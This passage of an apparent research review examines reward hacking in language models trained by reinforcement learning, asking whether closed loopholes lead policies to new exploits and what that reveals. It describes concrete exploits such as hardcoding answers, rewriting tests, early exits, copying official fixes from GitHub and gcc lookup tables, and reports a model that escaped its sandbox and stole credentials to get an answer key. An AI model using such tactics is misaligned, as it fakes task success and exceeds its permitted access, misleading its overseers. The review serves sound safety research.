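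Training contributed to this search. On the real regulations, the trained policy's plans covered 61% of the known amendments, while an untrained copy of the same model, prompted repeatedly with its own growing list of patches, covered 43%. But the researchers did not run the same training without patches, so the results don't show how much the patches redirected the policy.

Most runs lasted 10 rounds. The researchers extended five of them, all based on real regulations, to 100 rounds.

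| Rule system | Distinct loopholes counted | Patches added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The number of loopholes kept growing over the 100 rounds, although the best scores mostly came early. Judging by the pass rates in the last column, the accumulated patches seem to have eventually stopped most of what the policy tried, so the result is less alarming than it looks from the loophole counts alone.

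Increasing penalties worked less well than patching the loopholes. In separate runs, the researchers multiplied the scoring scheme's penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. This delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes the policy eventually found.

### A new loophole or the old one in disguise?

The loophole counts in these long runs overstate how often the policy moved to a new exploit, because many patches banned a plan's wording but not its mechanism. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, some later plans were the reworded exploits described earlier. The 65 loopholes counted in the airline run covered only seven of the ten known amendments.

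The median task from earlier shows the difference. Suppose a developer notices that the policy has memorised the answers to the two fixed tests, and she rejects any program that checks for the list 3, 1, 2. If the policy then stores both answers in a lookup table, it has returned to the same loophole in disguise, because the code still depends on the fixed tests. If it starts quitting before the tests run, it has moved to a different loophole.

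The developer can tell these cases apart by grading the new exploit with freshly generated tests, which remove the original flaw. If the exploit fails, as the lookup table does, her first patch never closed the loophole, but if it still passes, as the early exit does, the policy has found another one.

Replaying an old exploit is not enough to show that a loophole is closed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a repaired benchmark task in which the recorded exploit no longer retrieved the protected information. In one of seven fresh attempts by finished models, the model read the same information from another copy. After the researchers removed that copy, two models made further attempts and did not reach the information.

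The answer also depends on how a researcher defines the loophole. In this case, the second copy was a new loophole if the term refers to a particular file, because deleting the first file left the copy untouched. If the loophole is access to the protected information, the first repair was incomplete. A report that an agent migrated to another loophole should therefore state what the closure was supposed to block.

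### Planted loopholes ran out sooner

SocioHack also suggests that policies exhaust planted loopholes sooner than those in real regulations. The table shows the share of known loopholes the trained policy had covered after its first plan, its first five plans and all of its plans. Each counted plan used a newly discovered strategy.

| Rule systems | First plan | First five plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|
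| Real regulations | 44% | 57% | 61% |
| Planted loopholes in invented worlds | 41% | 51% | 52% |

The researchers say the policy levelled off much earlier in the invented worlds, where the loopholes were planted, than on the real regulations, but the difference is modest. After five plans, the policy had reached 97% of its final total in the invented worlds and 93% on the real regulations.

Their explanation is that each planted system centres on a single loophole, while real regulations have several that interact. After a patch closes that single loophole, the policy may seem to have stopped exploiting loopholes when it has only run out of known exploits.

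About a third of the policy's distinct strategies in the planted cases matched none of the known loopholes, compared with 13% for the real regulations. A language model decided which strategies matched, so some of the unmatched ones may be misclassified. The model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs in a test on the real regulations.

### Repairs during a large training run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail the repairs they made during a large training run. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. They audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days, and made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories over the run.

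Many of the fixes dealt with crashes, wrong reference answers or tasks that no agent could pass rather than with loopholes. The most common leak, found in 60 environments, gave agents some form of the reference answer, often through feedback or error messages.

Zarov and colleagues report that when one loophole was closed, agents often switched to another. In OpenSWE, a set of software-repair tasks, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history. The team removed the later history, but a subsequent audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the official change from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In a similar environment, SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

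Some environments needed to download software during setup, so the team could not disconnect them all from the internet. Instead, it wrote rules that allowed or blocked particular sites, paths and types of request, and tightened them before the agents began work.

The version history and the internet were separate loopholes, since removing the history did not affect downloads. In another environment, where the task was to write a C compiler, agents got around a narrow patch and kept using the original loophole. They could see the test programs and had access to an existing compiler, gcc. To catch memorised results, the grader used copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing.

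One agent ran gcc on the visible programs and stored the results in a table, indexed by a version of each program's code that ignored names, comments and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When Zarov and colleagues also changed how the programs wrote constants and added redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They regard newly generated test programs as the complete solution, because such programs remove the flaw that makes memorisation possible.

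The team followed the same principle in environments where agents had to build software from scratch. One supposed Rust server only started a Python server. In other environments, a Go program copied an existing library, and a C compiler produced code that called gcc. The team began checking the source code and build process to confirm that agents had written the software themselves, rather than blocking each trick separately.

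These episodes don't show that the repairs caused the change, because there was no comparison run. The team doesn't report how many downloads there were before it removed the version history, so some agents may already have been using GitHub.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes similar leaks in another training project, where models retrieved fixes from version history and copied existing implementations from elsewhere in the environment. The researchers removed the exposed history, build files, installed copies and parallel source folders, and protected the test files. Closing all the known routes leaves agents fewer alternatives, but it also prevents anyone from seeing whether agents would have switched to another route if only one had been closed.

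### Cases in which exploitation fell sharply

Closing a loophole does not always lead to another exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents in changing simulated environments, describes an agent that learned during reinforcement learning to insert increasingly complex code into its written actions. This led a judge model to approve wrong results. The researchers added a general check on writing style, and it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The check applied to every task, which may explain why it worked better than a rule against one particular string. The paper does not report the number of runs or the rate of hacking.

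Lu and colleagues' repair experiment, in which hacking stayed rare despite several kinds of loophole, also points this way.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) is the largest test with finished models. It compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in an ordinary environment and a hardened one. The tasks included processing data, investigating system logs and speeding up programs. Thaman tested four defences separately and together.

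| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Isolated grader with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four defences, the exploit rate fell by 88%, while task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the required answers from a file meant for the grader. Once that file was gone, o3 searched the log for the answers, as intended.

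The 6.5% baseline exploit rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 models' main exploit rates average 4.6%. Their success rates average 83.1%, which matches the baseline success rate. The 6.5% figure may include harder versions of the tasks, on which the exploit rates average 9.2%. Either way, Thaman detected little exploitation with the combined defences in place.

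Testing each defence separately gives some indication of whether models switched exploits. If they had always found another route, the exploit rate would have stayed near 6.5%. It fell by between 20% and 42%, depending on the defence. But the four reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the total exploitation, so some defences must have stopped the same exploits. Without a breakdown of the remaining exploits under each defence, it is impossible to tell how many came from switching.

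These models were not trained further in the hardened environment. A model may try another exploit during a task, but success doesn't make it more likely to use that exploit next time. Thaman's results therefore show how already trained models respond to better defences, but not what they would learn if training continued.

The measured rates may also omit some switching, because Thaman's detector uses fixed rules for six categories of exploit. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but the detector could still have missed a model that switched to an unfamiliar exploit in the hardened environment.

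## What does a move to another loophole show about what the agent learned?

Suppose a policy has learned to hardcode answers. A developer closes that loophole, and after more training the policy starts exiting before the tests run. Training may have reinforced early exits because they still earned reward (plain reinforcement). The policy may have learned several tricks in its first run and switched to another (a toolkit). Or it may have learned to work out what the grader accepts and to produce it in any way still available (reward-seeking).

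After a developer closes every loophole she knows of, the remaining danger depends on what the agent learned. Under plain reinforcement, the danger is exploits that the policy already produces occasionally. If the agent has a toolkit of learned tricks, the danger extends to any environment where one of them works. A reward-seeking policy may exploit any flaw it can find, including kinds that no training run contained.

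### The case for each explanation

Plain reinforcement is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, because GRPO makes rewarded outputs more probable whatever else the policy has learned. The best evidence for it is that another exploit spread almost as quickly when Lyu and colleagues blocked the original one from the start. Those policies had never earned reward from the blocked exploit, so practising it can't have taught them anything that helped with the other one.

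The exploits in those runs were also fixed strings such as "{", which a small model can repeat without any concept of a judge. The policy did not search for weaknesses either. One run had no planted strings and used a judge that other researchers' policies had exploited. In that run, the policy produced only five worthless answers of the known kinds in 76,800 outputs, and none of them spread.

An agent that moves to another loophole may have learned a toolkit of separate exploits. When different tasks need different exploits, a policy gets the most reward by learning several and using whichever one fits. The models trained by Yudelson and Ivanov tampered with tests, copied expected outputs, and put fake modules where Python would load them instead of the real ones. When a task asked for a compression algorithm, one exploit saved the data to a file and returned a short string in place of the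 compressed version. A policy with several exploits can try another when one stops working. A toolkit would also explain why a policy hacks some tasks and not others, since it would hack only where one of its exploits fits.

The same variety can also support an argument for reward-seeking. Exploits that differ from task to task were all accepted by the grader, so a single habit of working out what the grader will accept could explain them all. It could also explain honest work wherever the grader is sound. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and lets its beliefs about that grader guide its behaviour. A policy that collects a lot of reward without representing the grader doesn't count. The definition leaves open whether the model values reward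 for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it allows a model to seek reward in coding tasks but not in conversation.

The explanations overlap, because a policy would also acquire a toolkit or a habit of reward-seeking through reinforcement. The dispute is whether reinforcement alone can explain a given move to another loophole.

### What each explanation predicts

Many training runs can't show whether the policy would switch loopholes at once or only after more training, because only the training algorithm receives the score. If the prompt looks the same before and after the closure, the policy can't react until updates have changed its weights, whatever it has learned. A slow switch in such a run is therefore no evidence against a toolkit or reward-seeking.

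To test for an immediate switch, researchers have to stop training and let the agent see its exploit fail, for instance by letting it run the tests and try again. They also need to compare it with the untrained model, because a capable model may try something else after a failure even without practice at hacking. Plain reinforcement gives no reason to expect the trained agent to turn to other exploits more readily than the untrained model. If the agent has learned a toolkit of exploits, it should switch to another one it practised. If it has learned to seek reward, it should also look for a new exploit when the old ones fail.

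Another test compares how quickly a practised exploiter and a fresh policy learn a second exploit. Under plain reinforcement, the two should learn at the same speed if they start with the same propensity, the same acceptance rate and the same value for each reward. Equal propensity alone is not enough. Suppose each policy produces one early exit in a group of eight attempts. The practised policy's other seven attempts are hardcoded answers that no longer earn reward, so its early exit is the only success and has an advantage of 2.47. The fresh policy also solves the task honestly three times, so its early exit is one of four successes and has an advantage of only 0.94. The practised policy would be pushed more than twice as strongly towards early exits without having learned anything general. Using problems that neither policy can solve honestly would remove this difference.

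Matching the propensities can also hide part of a general tendency. If practice has made the policy more willing to attack graders, it will already produce more early exits than it did at the start. Seeding the fresh policy with early exits until the rates match removes that difference, so researchers should also report the propensities from before the matching. Even after matching, reward-seeking predicts that the practised policy will beat the fresh one, because each reward strengthens a habit that applies to every problem. A toolkit predicts this only if the second exploit is a variation on an old one.

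Researchers can test whether a model learned a toolkit of exploits or learned to seek reward by giving it a kind of loophole it never met in training. They have to check that the model is able to exploit this loophole, which they can do by asking it to find the flaw. Another test keeps the tasks the same and changes what the model believes about the grader.

| Test | Plain reinforcement | Toolkit | Reward-seeking |
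|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees its exploit fail, with no further training | No more switching than in the untrained model | Switches to another practised exploit | Switches to a practised exploit or looks for a new one |
| Matched race to learn an unfamiliar exploit | Practised policy no faster | Faster only if an old trick can be adapted | Practised policy faster |
| Held-out loophole, with no further training | About the untrained rate | Exploits it if an old trick fits | Exploits it if it can find the flaw |
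| New belief about what the grader rewards | No change | No change | Behaviour follows the belief |

Researchers can distinguish plain reinforcement from a toolkit only by testing an agent that has stopped training and can see its exploit fail. Distinguishing a toolkit from reward-seeking requires either a held-out loophole that none of the agent's old tricks fit or a change to one of the agent's beliefs. Plain reinforcement and reward-seeking differ on all four tests, but only the matched race can distinguish them during training.

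### How quickly practised exploiters switched

Beigi and colleagues ran the experiment most like the race, closing loopholes mid-run. They didn't tell the policy about the change, so its gradual move to the remaining exploit fits every explanation. But they also showed saved copies of the policy a fixed program and asked each copy whether the program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. Two judge models scored the answers.

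After the closure, the policy's explanations of the exploit that still worked improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more. This suggests that the policy had learned more than a few rewarded strings. However, the gap depends on the thresholds chosen, and a few early rewards could have improved the explanations before visibly changing behaviour.

The policy's assessment of its own exploits had also changed during the original run. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% didn't do the task. The policy could evidently distinguish a program that passed the tests from a correct one, but this ability did not force it to hack. Even after the complete tests had nearly ended its hacking, the share of hacks it could fully diagnose when questioned stayed at about 73%.

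After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones. Hacking reached 25% of outputs in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The faster rise is not clear evidence of a lasting tendency to hack, because the policy was returning to loopholes it had already exploited and started from a hacking rate of 3%. If the time needed were inversely proportional to exposure, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, a fresh policy that hacked in 0.4% of outputs would need about 7.5 times as long, which would account for the whole difference. A fair test would start both policies at the same hacking rate on a loophole that neither had practised.

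Beigi and colleagues also identified patterns of activation in the model associated with judging correctness, predicting what the tests accept and reasoning about exploits. Removing all three patterns cut hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%. The patterns also carried over to kinds of exploit that the researchers had left out when deriving them.

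The exploits therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, which would be hard to explain if training had only reinforced unrelated outputs. The agent may still have learned a toolkit of tricks, since they could all rely on the same ability to predict what the tests accept. Removing the patterns also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, so the effect was not specific to hacking.

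### Do agents exploit loopholes they have never met?

Research on whether reward hacking spreads between tasks began before these environments existed. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for 15 rounds on its own highest-scoring answers to four sets of multiple-choice tasks with flawed rewards, such as rewards for agreeing with the user's opinion. On four other sets, the rate of hacking rose to 2.6 times its earlier level on average, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. The model also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated.

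In the same year, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied how specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its spirit, can develop into something worse. When they trained away an early form of gaming, later forms became less common but did not disappear, so the forms were evidently connected.

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are old and neither study closed one loophole during training while leaving others open. Later work has added realistic programming tasks and ways to distinguish a model's willingness to hack from its ability to do so.

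EleutherAI used djinn to separate a model's ability to exploit new loopholes from its willingness to. It fine-tuned models for ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B were about equally able, since both found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. But only GPT-OSS had become willing to use them unasked. It used about 25%, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

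Learning 13 narrow tricks doesn't easily explain GPT-OSS's result. But a model could have learned the broader trick of searching for the hints in djinn's problem descriptions, which would also work on the held-out problems and perhaps nowhere else. The models were also trained by supervised fine-tuning on ready-made exploits, which mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. A policy may learn different things when it is rewarded for its own attempts.

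Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on a numbers game, where cheating meant altering the test or the problem, then checked whether the models also cheated on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem. A monitor flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned constants to pass them. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before training to 41% after for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B.

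Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards, because the technique they used on HumanEval differed from the one they used in the game. Agreement between the monitor and human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. The share of exploits could also rise if the models produced fewer honest solutions, but for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, honest passes would have to fall by about 94% to explain the whole increase.

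Penalising cheating in the numbers game also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, a larger drop than one would expect if training had acted on each exploit separately. But the original models already hardcoded answers occasionally, so the result shows that they became more likely to use a familiar trick, not that they could discover new ones.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between behaviours with even less in common. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. No single coding trick could explain both changes. But detectors transferred poorly between code gaming and the other behaviours, scoring 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. If one general tendency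 produced all these behaviours, the detectors picked up little of it.

### Why Yudelson and Ivanov favour a toolkit

Yudelson and Ivanov also found that hacking spread to new environments, but they think it spread too unevenly to reflect a general drive to pursue reward. They argue that such a drive should have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever the reward could be gamed, but hacking rose most in coding tasks and in tasks where the scoring was obvious. Their best guess is that the models learned a wide set of tricks along with a mild inclination to use them.

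The models also gave up early in unfamiliar environments. During training, they went through one strategy after another until something worked, but in new environments they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, they rarely searched the files to find the reward function and see how to game it, but they succeeded whenever they did. In a number-guessing task, they took the most highly rewarded action once they had found it, but seldom explored enough to find it.

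This difference between familiar and unfamiliar environments is what we would expect if the models had learned a toolkit of exploits, but they could also find at least some exploits that nobody had shown them. In a task about speeding up calculations, Yudelson and Ivanov expected the model to use more processors than it was allowed. Instead, it computed results in advance and reused them during the timed run. Hacking also increased on some tasks that had nothing to do with software.

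Yudelson and Ivanov list several reasons for caution. Nearly all their environments involved software, so the tricks may have suited other software tasks best. The training may have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi K2.5, which was harder to train. The models may have lacked the ability to work out unfamiliar rewards. The training also included a small length penalty, which could have taught the models not to explore. The penalty weakens the argument from giving up early, because a reward-seeking model would also stop early if it had learned that long attempts reduce reward.

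The models showed almost no wider misbehaviour in tests of their character or in simulated sabotage. This result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because even a reward-seeking model would be unlikely to misbehave where misbehaviour earns no reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking without using an exploit. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The two styles were equally correct ways of building a list. If each copy writes in the style that graders prefer in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with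 EU law in place of users.

They applied this test to models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained to hack by editing test files. The base models were GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, which Yudelson and Ivanov also used, though the training runs may have been different. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model used a style when it believed the grader preferred that style than when it believed the other party did.

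| Model | Before hacking training | After hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b, average over three opposing parties | 33 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 120b, grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three opposing parties | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 | 7 |

If GPT-OSS had learned only a collection of tricks for editing test files, it would have had no reason to change how it builds lists. That change is the clearest evidence here that it learned something more. Kimi changed less, which fits Redwood's impression that hacking training had affected it less.

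The test has weaknesses. Fine-tuning on the documents may change more than the intended belief, and a model that shows no effect may not have recalled the documents. The tasks were also short, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results.

Training that isn't designed to teach hacking may have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed they reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

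These findings conflict less with Yudelson and Ivanov's than they first appear to. The documents in the belief test state what the grader rewards, while the model in the maze had to find this out for itself. A model may readily follow the grader once it knows what earns reward, yet make little effort to discover it. This would explain why Yudelson and Ivanov saw large gains where the scoring was obvious. It would also mean that their toolkit includes some reward-seeking, which is consistent with their description of a "light drive" to use hacks.

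In August 2026, Anthropic described a model that searched much harder. The company had trained this model, which was the size of its Opus models, on 80 of its production environments that it knew had loopholes. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint from before the hacking training never made such unauthorised attacks. In its written reasoning, the model showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well.

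The same model behaved as intended where no grader was apparent. Anthropic found no sign that it tried to protect itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode (the attempt at hand), and therefore describes it as seeking reward within the episode. A toolkit could explain the attacks only if the tricks practised in training were already close to breaking into systems. The model and its environments differed from Yudelson and Ivanov's in too many ways to tell why it went so much further. The results also come from new situations rather than from closing one of several loopholes.

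### How much a migration rate can show

A migration rate is how often policies move to another loophole, but all three explanations can predict a high rate. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking the explanations equally likely. The table gives invented probabilities for three successive results, treated as independent, and shows how likely she considers each explanation after each result.

| Result | Plain reinforcement | Toolkit | Reward-seeking | Her view afterwards, in the same order |
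|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy migrates during training | 90% | 90% | 90% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| With training stopped, it sees an exploit fail and switches to a practised one | 10% | 90% | 90% | 5%, 47%, 47% |
| It exploits a held-out loophole that no old trick fits | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1%, 11%, 88% |

The migration does not help a researcher decide between the explanations. Even a migration rate of 100% would be compatible with plain reinforcement, and it would give no separate support to a toolkit or to reward-seeking. In the branches run by Beigi and colleagues, for example, all three exploits had been earning full reward until the closure, so the policy may already have been producing each of them often enough for plain reinforcement to account for the migration.

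A migration can count against plain reinforcement if the policy moves to a loophole whose exposure, measured when the old one closed, was too low for reinforcement to explain the move. Suppose a practised policy in Lyu and colleagues' set-up lost its exploit and within 50 steps took up another with an exposure of 0.2, about a tenth of the lowest at which any exploit spread in the main runs. Reinforcement of the new exploit alone would explain this poorly. The researchers would have reason to think that practice had taught the policy something it could use elsewhere, but they would still need a held-out loophole or a changed belief to tell whether it had learned a set of tricks or a habit of pursuing reward.

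## When does the absence of a move show that the agent learned the intended task?

Suppose the developer closes the hardcoding loophole, keeps training and sees no rise in test editing or early exits. The policy may have learned to compute medians. But perhaps it had no realistic chance to learn another exploit, or it learned one that her detectors don't cover. She can check most of these alternatives.

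| Why no other exploit spread | How to check |
|---|---|
| The policy almost never produces the open exploits | Measure their propensity in a large sample when the loophole closes |
| Earlier training drove them out of its outputs | Compare that propensity with the original checkpoint's |
| The tasks are easy, so an exploit gains little | Repeat the closure on harder problems |
| The run was too short | Calculate the expected wait and train for longer |
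| The policy moved to a loophole that nobody planted | Apply a gold check and read the rewarded outputs that fail it |
| The policy stopped attempting the task | Track gold-check accuracy and count empty or constant answers |

### Missing exploits, easy tasks and abandoned tasks

A routine evaluation can be too small to show whether training can reach an exploit. Lyu and colleagues sampled 200 outputs every ten steps. An exploit that appears in none of 200 outputs could still have a propensity as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 256 outputs per training step and an acceptance rate of 60%, it would then earn 2.3 rewards per step. Exploits usually spread at that level in Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems. If the exploit is absent from a sample of 4,000 outputs, the upper bound falls to about 0.1 rewards per step.

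Exploits can also disappear during training. The strings that Lyu and colleagues seeded became rarer unless the judge accepted them. Closing a loophole may not bring back exploits that have disappeared in this way.

Easy problems can hide a tendency to hack, because an exploit gains little when honest answers already earn the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that, in tests of five already trained models, hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Hacking also came to dominate earlier when Deng and colleagues ordered training problems from easy to hard. They suggest this is because correct solutions are rarer late in such a run and so compete less with exploits. An agent that doesn't hack on easy problems may therefore start hacking when it reaches hard ones. The harder problems used as a check must still be solvable, or the agent can't show that it has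 learned the task.

A policy that has stopped trying may earn no reward or a good deal of it. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues used, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed an error for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest one, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. In another, agents wrote graphics drivers, and most of the visible compilation tests expected a failure. The three highest-scoring submissions got between 0.71 and 0.76, mostly by refusing to compile anything, while the best honest driver got 0.37.

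Detectors for hardcoding, test editing and early exits could miss all of these. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that empty, constant and always-failing answers score about zero. They also look for large clusters of sessions with the same score.

### How long to wait

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold after it had produced between 234 and 804 rewards. Dividing these numbers by an exploit's exposure (its expected rewards per step) gives a rough estimate of how many steps pass before it takes hold, assuming the rate stays constant.

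With 256 outputs per step and an acceptance rate of 60%, an exploit with a propensity of 4% produces an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 6.1 rewards per step. With a propensity of 0.3%, it produces only 0.46.

The rate rises because each reward makes the exploit more common. In the main runs, the first exploits were rewarded at a rate that averaged 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate over the period before they took hold. The last column divides the shortest wait by 2.6 and the longest by 1.2.

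| Propensity | Rewards per step at the start | Wait at a constant rate | Wait as the rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.1 | 38 to 131 steps | 15 to 109 steps |
| 0.3% | 0.46 | 508 to 1,745 steps | 195 to 1,454 steps |

A run of 300 steps is long enough for the common exploit to take hold, but it would probably end before the rare one did. The timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs gives about 43 steps for the common exploit and 625 for the rare one. The 625 figure is an extrapolation, since no exploit spread in any main run if it earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step at the start.

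By the same arithmetic, a 300-step run can test only for exploits that start at a high enough rate. In the slowest case, an exploit needs 804 rewards and its rate is only 1.2 times the starting one, so it has to start at about 2.2 rewards per step. At an acceptance rate of 60%, this requires a propensity of about 1.5%. An exploit that starts above 2.2 rewards per step may still not take hold, since one run stayed free of exploitation even though its leading exploit started at 2.74.

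When researchers close a loophole mid-run, the wait should be counted from the closure and calculated from the propensity measured at that point. Training for longer doesn't always help, because if honest solutions raise the grader's average acceptance rate above the exploit's, the exploit declines however long the run lasts. Its absence then shows that honest solutions were accepted more often on these problems, but the policy might still use the exploit on harder ones.

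The figure of 234 to 804 rewards comes from one small model and one training recipe, and other recipes can have very different timing. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four new orders for the same problems. On average, these delayed the step at which half the outputs were hacks by 97% compared with four ordinary orders. At less than half the usual learning rate, hacking seems never to have reached this level before training ended. The evidence is that two different methods of estimating the step had no error for that recipe, as one would expect if every run was recorded at its last step.

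Timing also varies between repeated runs of one recipe. Deng and colleagues found that the median estimated from five runs differed from the median of five further runs by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. Exploitation may not occur at all in some runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment of ten runs on mathematics problems that used the same kind of judge and differed only in their random seed. Only five of the ten collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

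A single run without migration is weak evidence that the agent learned the intended task. If none of five runs shows migration, the true migration rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If none of ten runs does, this upper limit falls to 26%.

### Quiet periods can end

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe policies that failed at hacking, went back to honest attempts and later hacked successfully. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested this. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

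In roughly the first ten steps, the policies often rewrote the tests. Most attempts failed because the new tests still checked the answers, and the policies' own solutions could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the policies mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then began rewriting the tests again, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail, and hacking soon dominated.

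Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When they could not alter the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models that had never had access to the tests.

These policies did not migrate, since no loophole had been closed and they returned to the same one with a better exploit. But closing a loophole could lead to a similar sequence, because the exploit the policy has practised then fails. A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have seen ten steps, or about 2,560 outputs, in which the policy mostly made honest attempts. A gold check would have shown that few of them were correct.

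Wu and Tang reduced the reward for honest work by restricting how many correct outputs could count towards each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models began hacking successfully sooner when the limit was lower.

When easy problems replaced the hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and did not return to hacking during the run. Llama, which solved fewer problems, still returned to hacking. Phi-4-mini's honest behaviour therefore depended on the mix of problems, and a developer who saw only the easier mix could have wrongly concluded that the model had changed for good.

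Hacking can also seem to have stopped because the prompt has changed. Khalifa and colleagues added to the training prompt a sentence that invited the exploit. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the behaviour from carrying over to other prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time during training and hardly ever once the sentence was removed. A researcher who evaluates the policy only under a new prompt could miss hacking that continues under the old one, so she should also test for migration under the training prompt.

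### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to occur, included to show that the experiment could have detected it. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer outside the required answer box. Their policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted outputs. This showed that the training set-up could produce exploitation within 300 steps and that their measurements would detect it.

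They also used the result to decide which other judges were worth testing. Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the planted strings, so even the most promising exploit would have earned fewer than 0.17 rewards per step, or about 50 in a whole run. They did not train against it because the run would almost certainly have shown no exploitation, regardless of the policy's tendency to exploit loopholes.

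A closure experiment needs the same kind of control. Researchers can copy the policy at the moment of closure and give the copy one extra loophole that similar policies are known to find within the planned number of steps. If the copy doesn't find it, the run was too short or the policy explored too little, and the lack of migration in the main run is only weak evidence that the agent learned the intended task. The extra loophole should be left out of the main run because the policy could learn to exploit it first and then not learn to exploit the ones under study. It should also be about as hard to find as the loopholes left open, since finding an easy one doesn't show that the policy could have found a hard one.

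Researchers can tell which open exploits a run has tested, even if none spread, by measuring the policy's propensity for each one again after the closure. Suppose the policy still edits the test file in 2% of its outputs but exits early in only 0.01%, and the grader accepts both every time. Test editing earns about five rewards per step, so it should take hold within 157 steps if it behaves like the exploits in the judge experiments. Early exits would need at least 9,000 steps at a constant rate. If neither spreads within 300 steps, the run has tested test editing but was too short to test early exits.

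Researchers could fine-tune the policy on a few examples of early exits so that it can find them again during training. This changes the policy, so the copy with every loophole open should get the same examples.

### Searching for unplanned exploits

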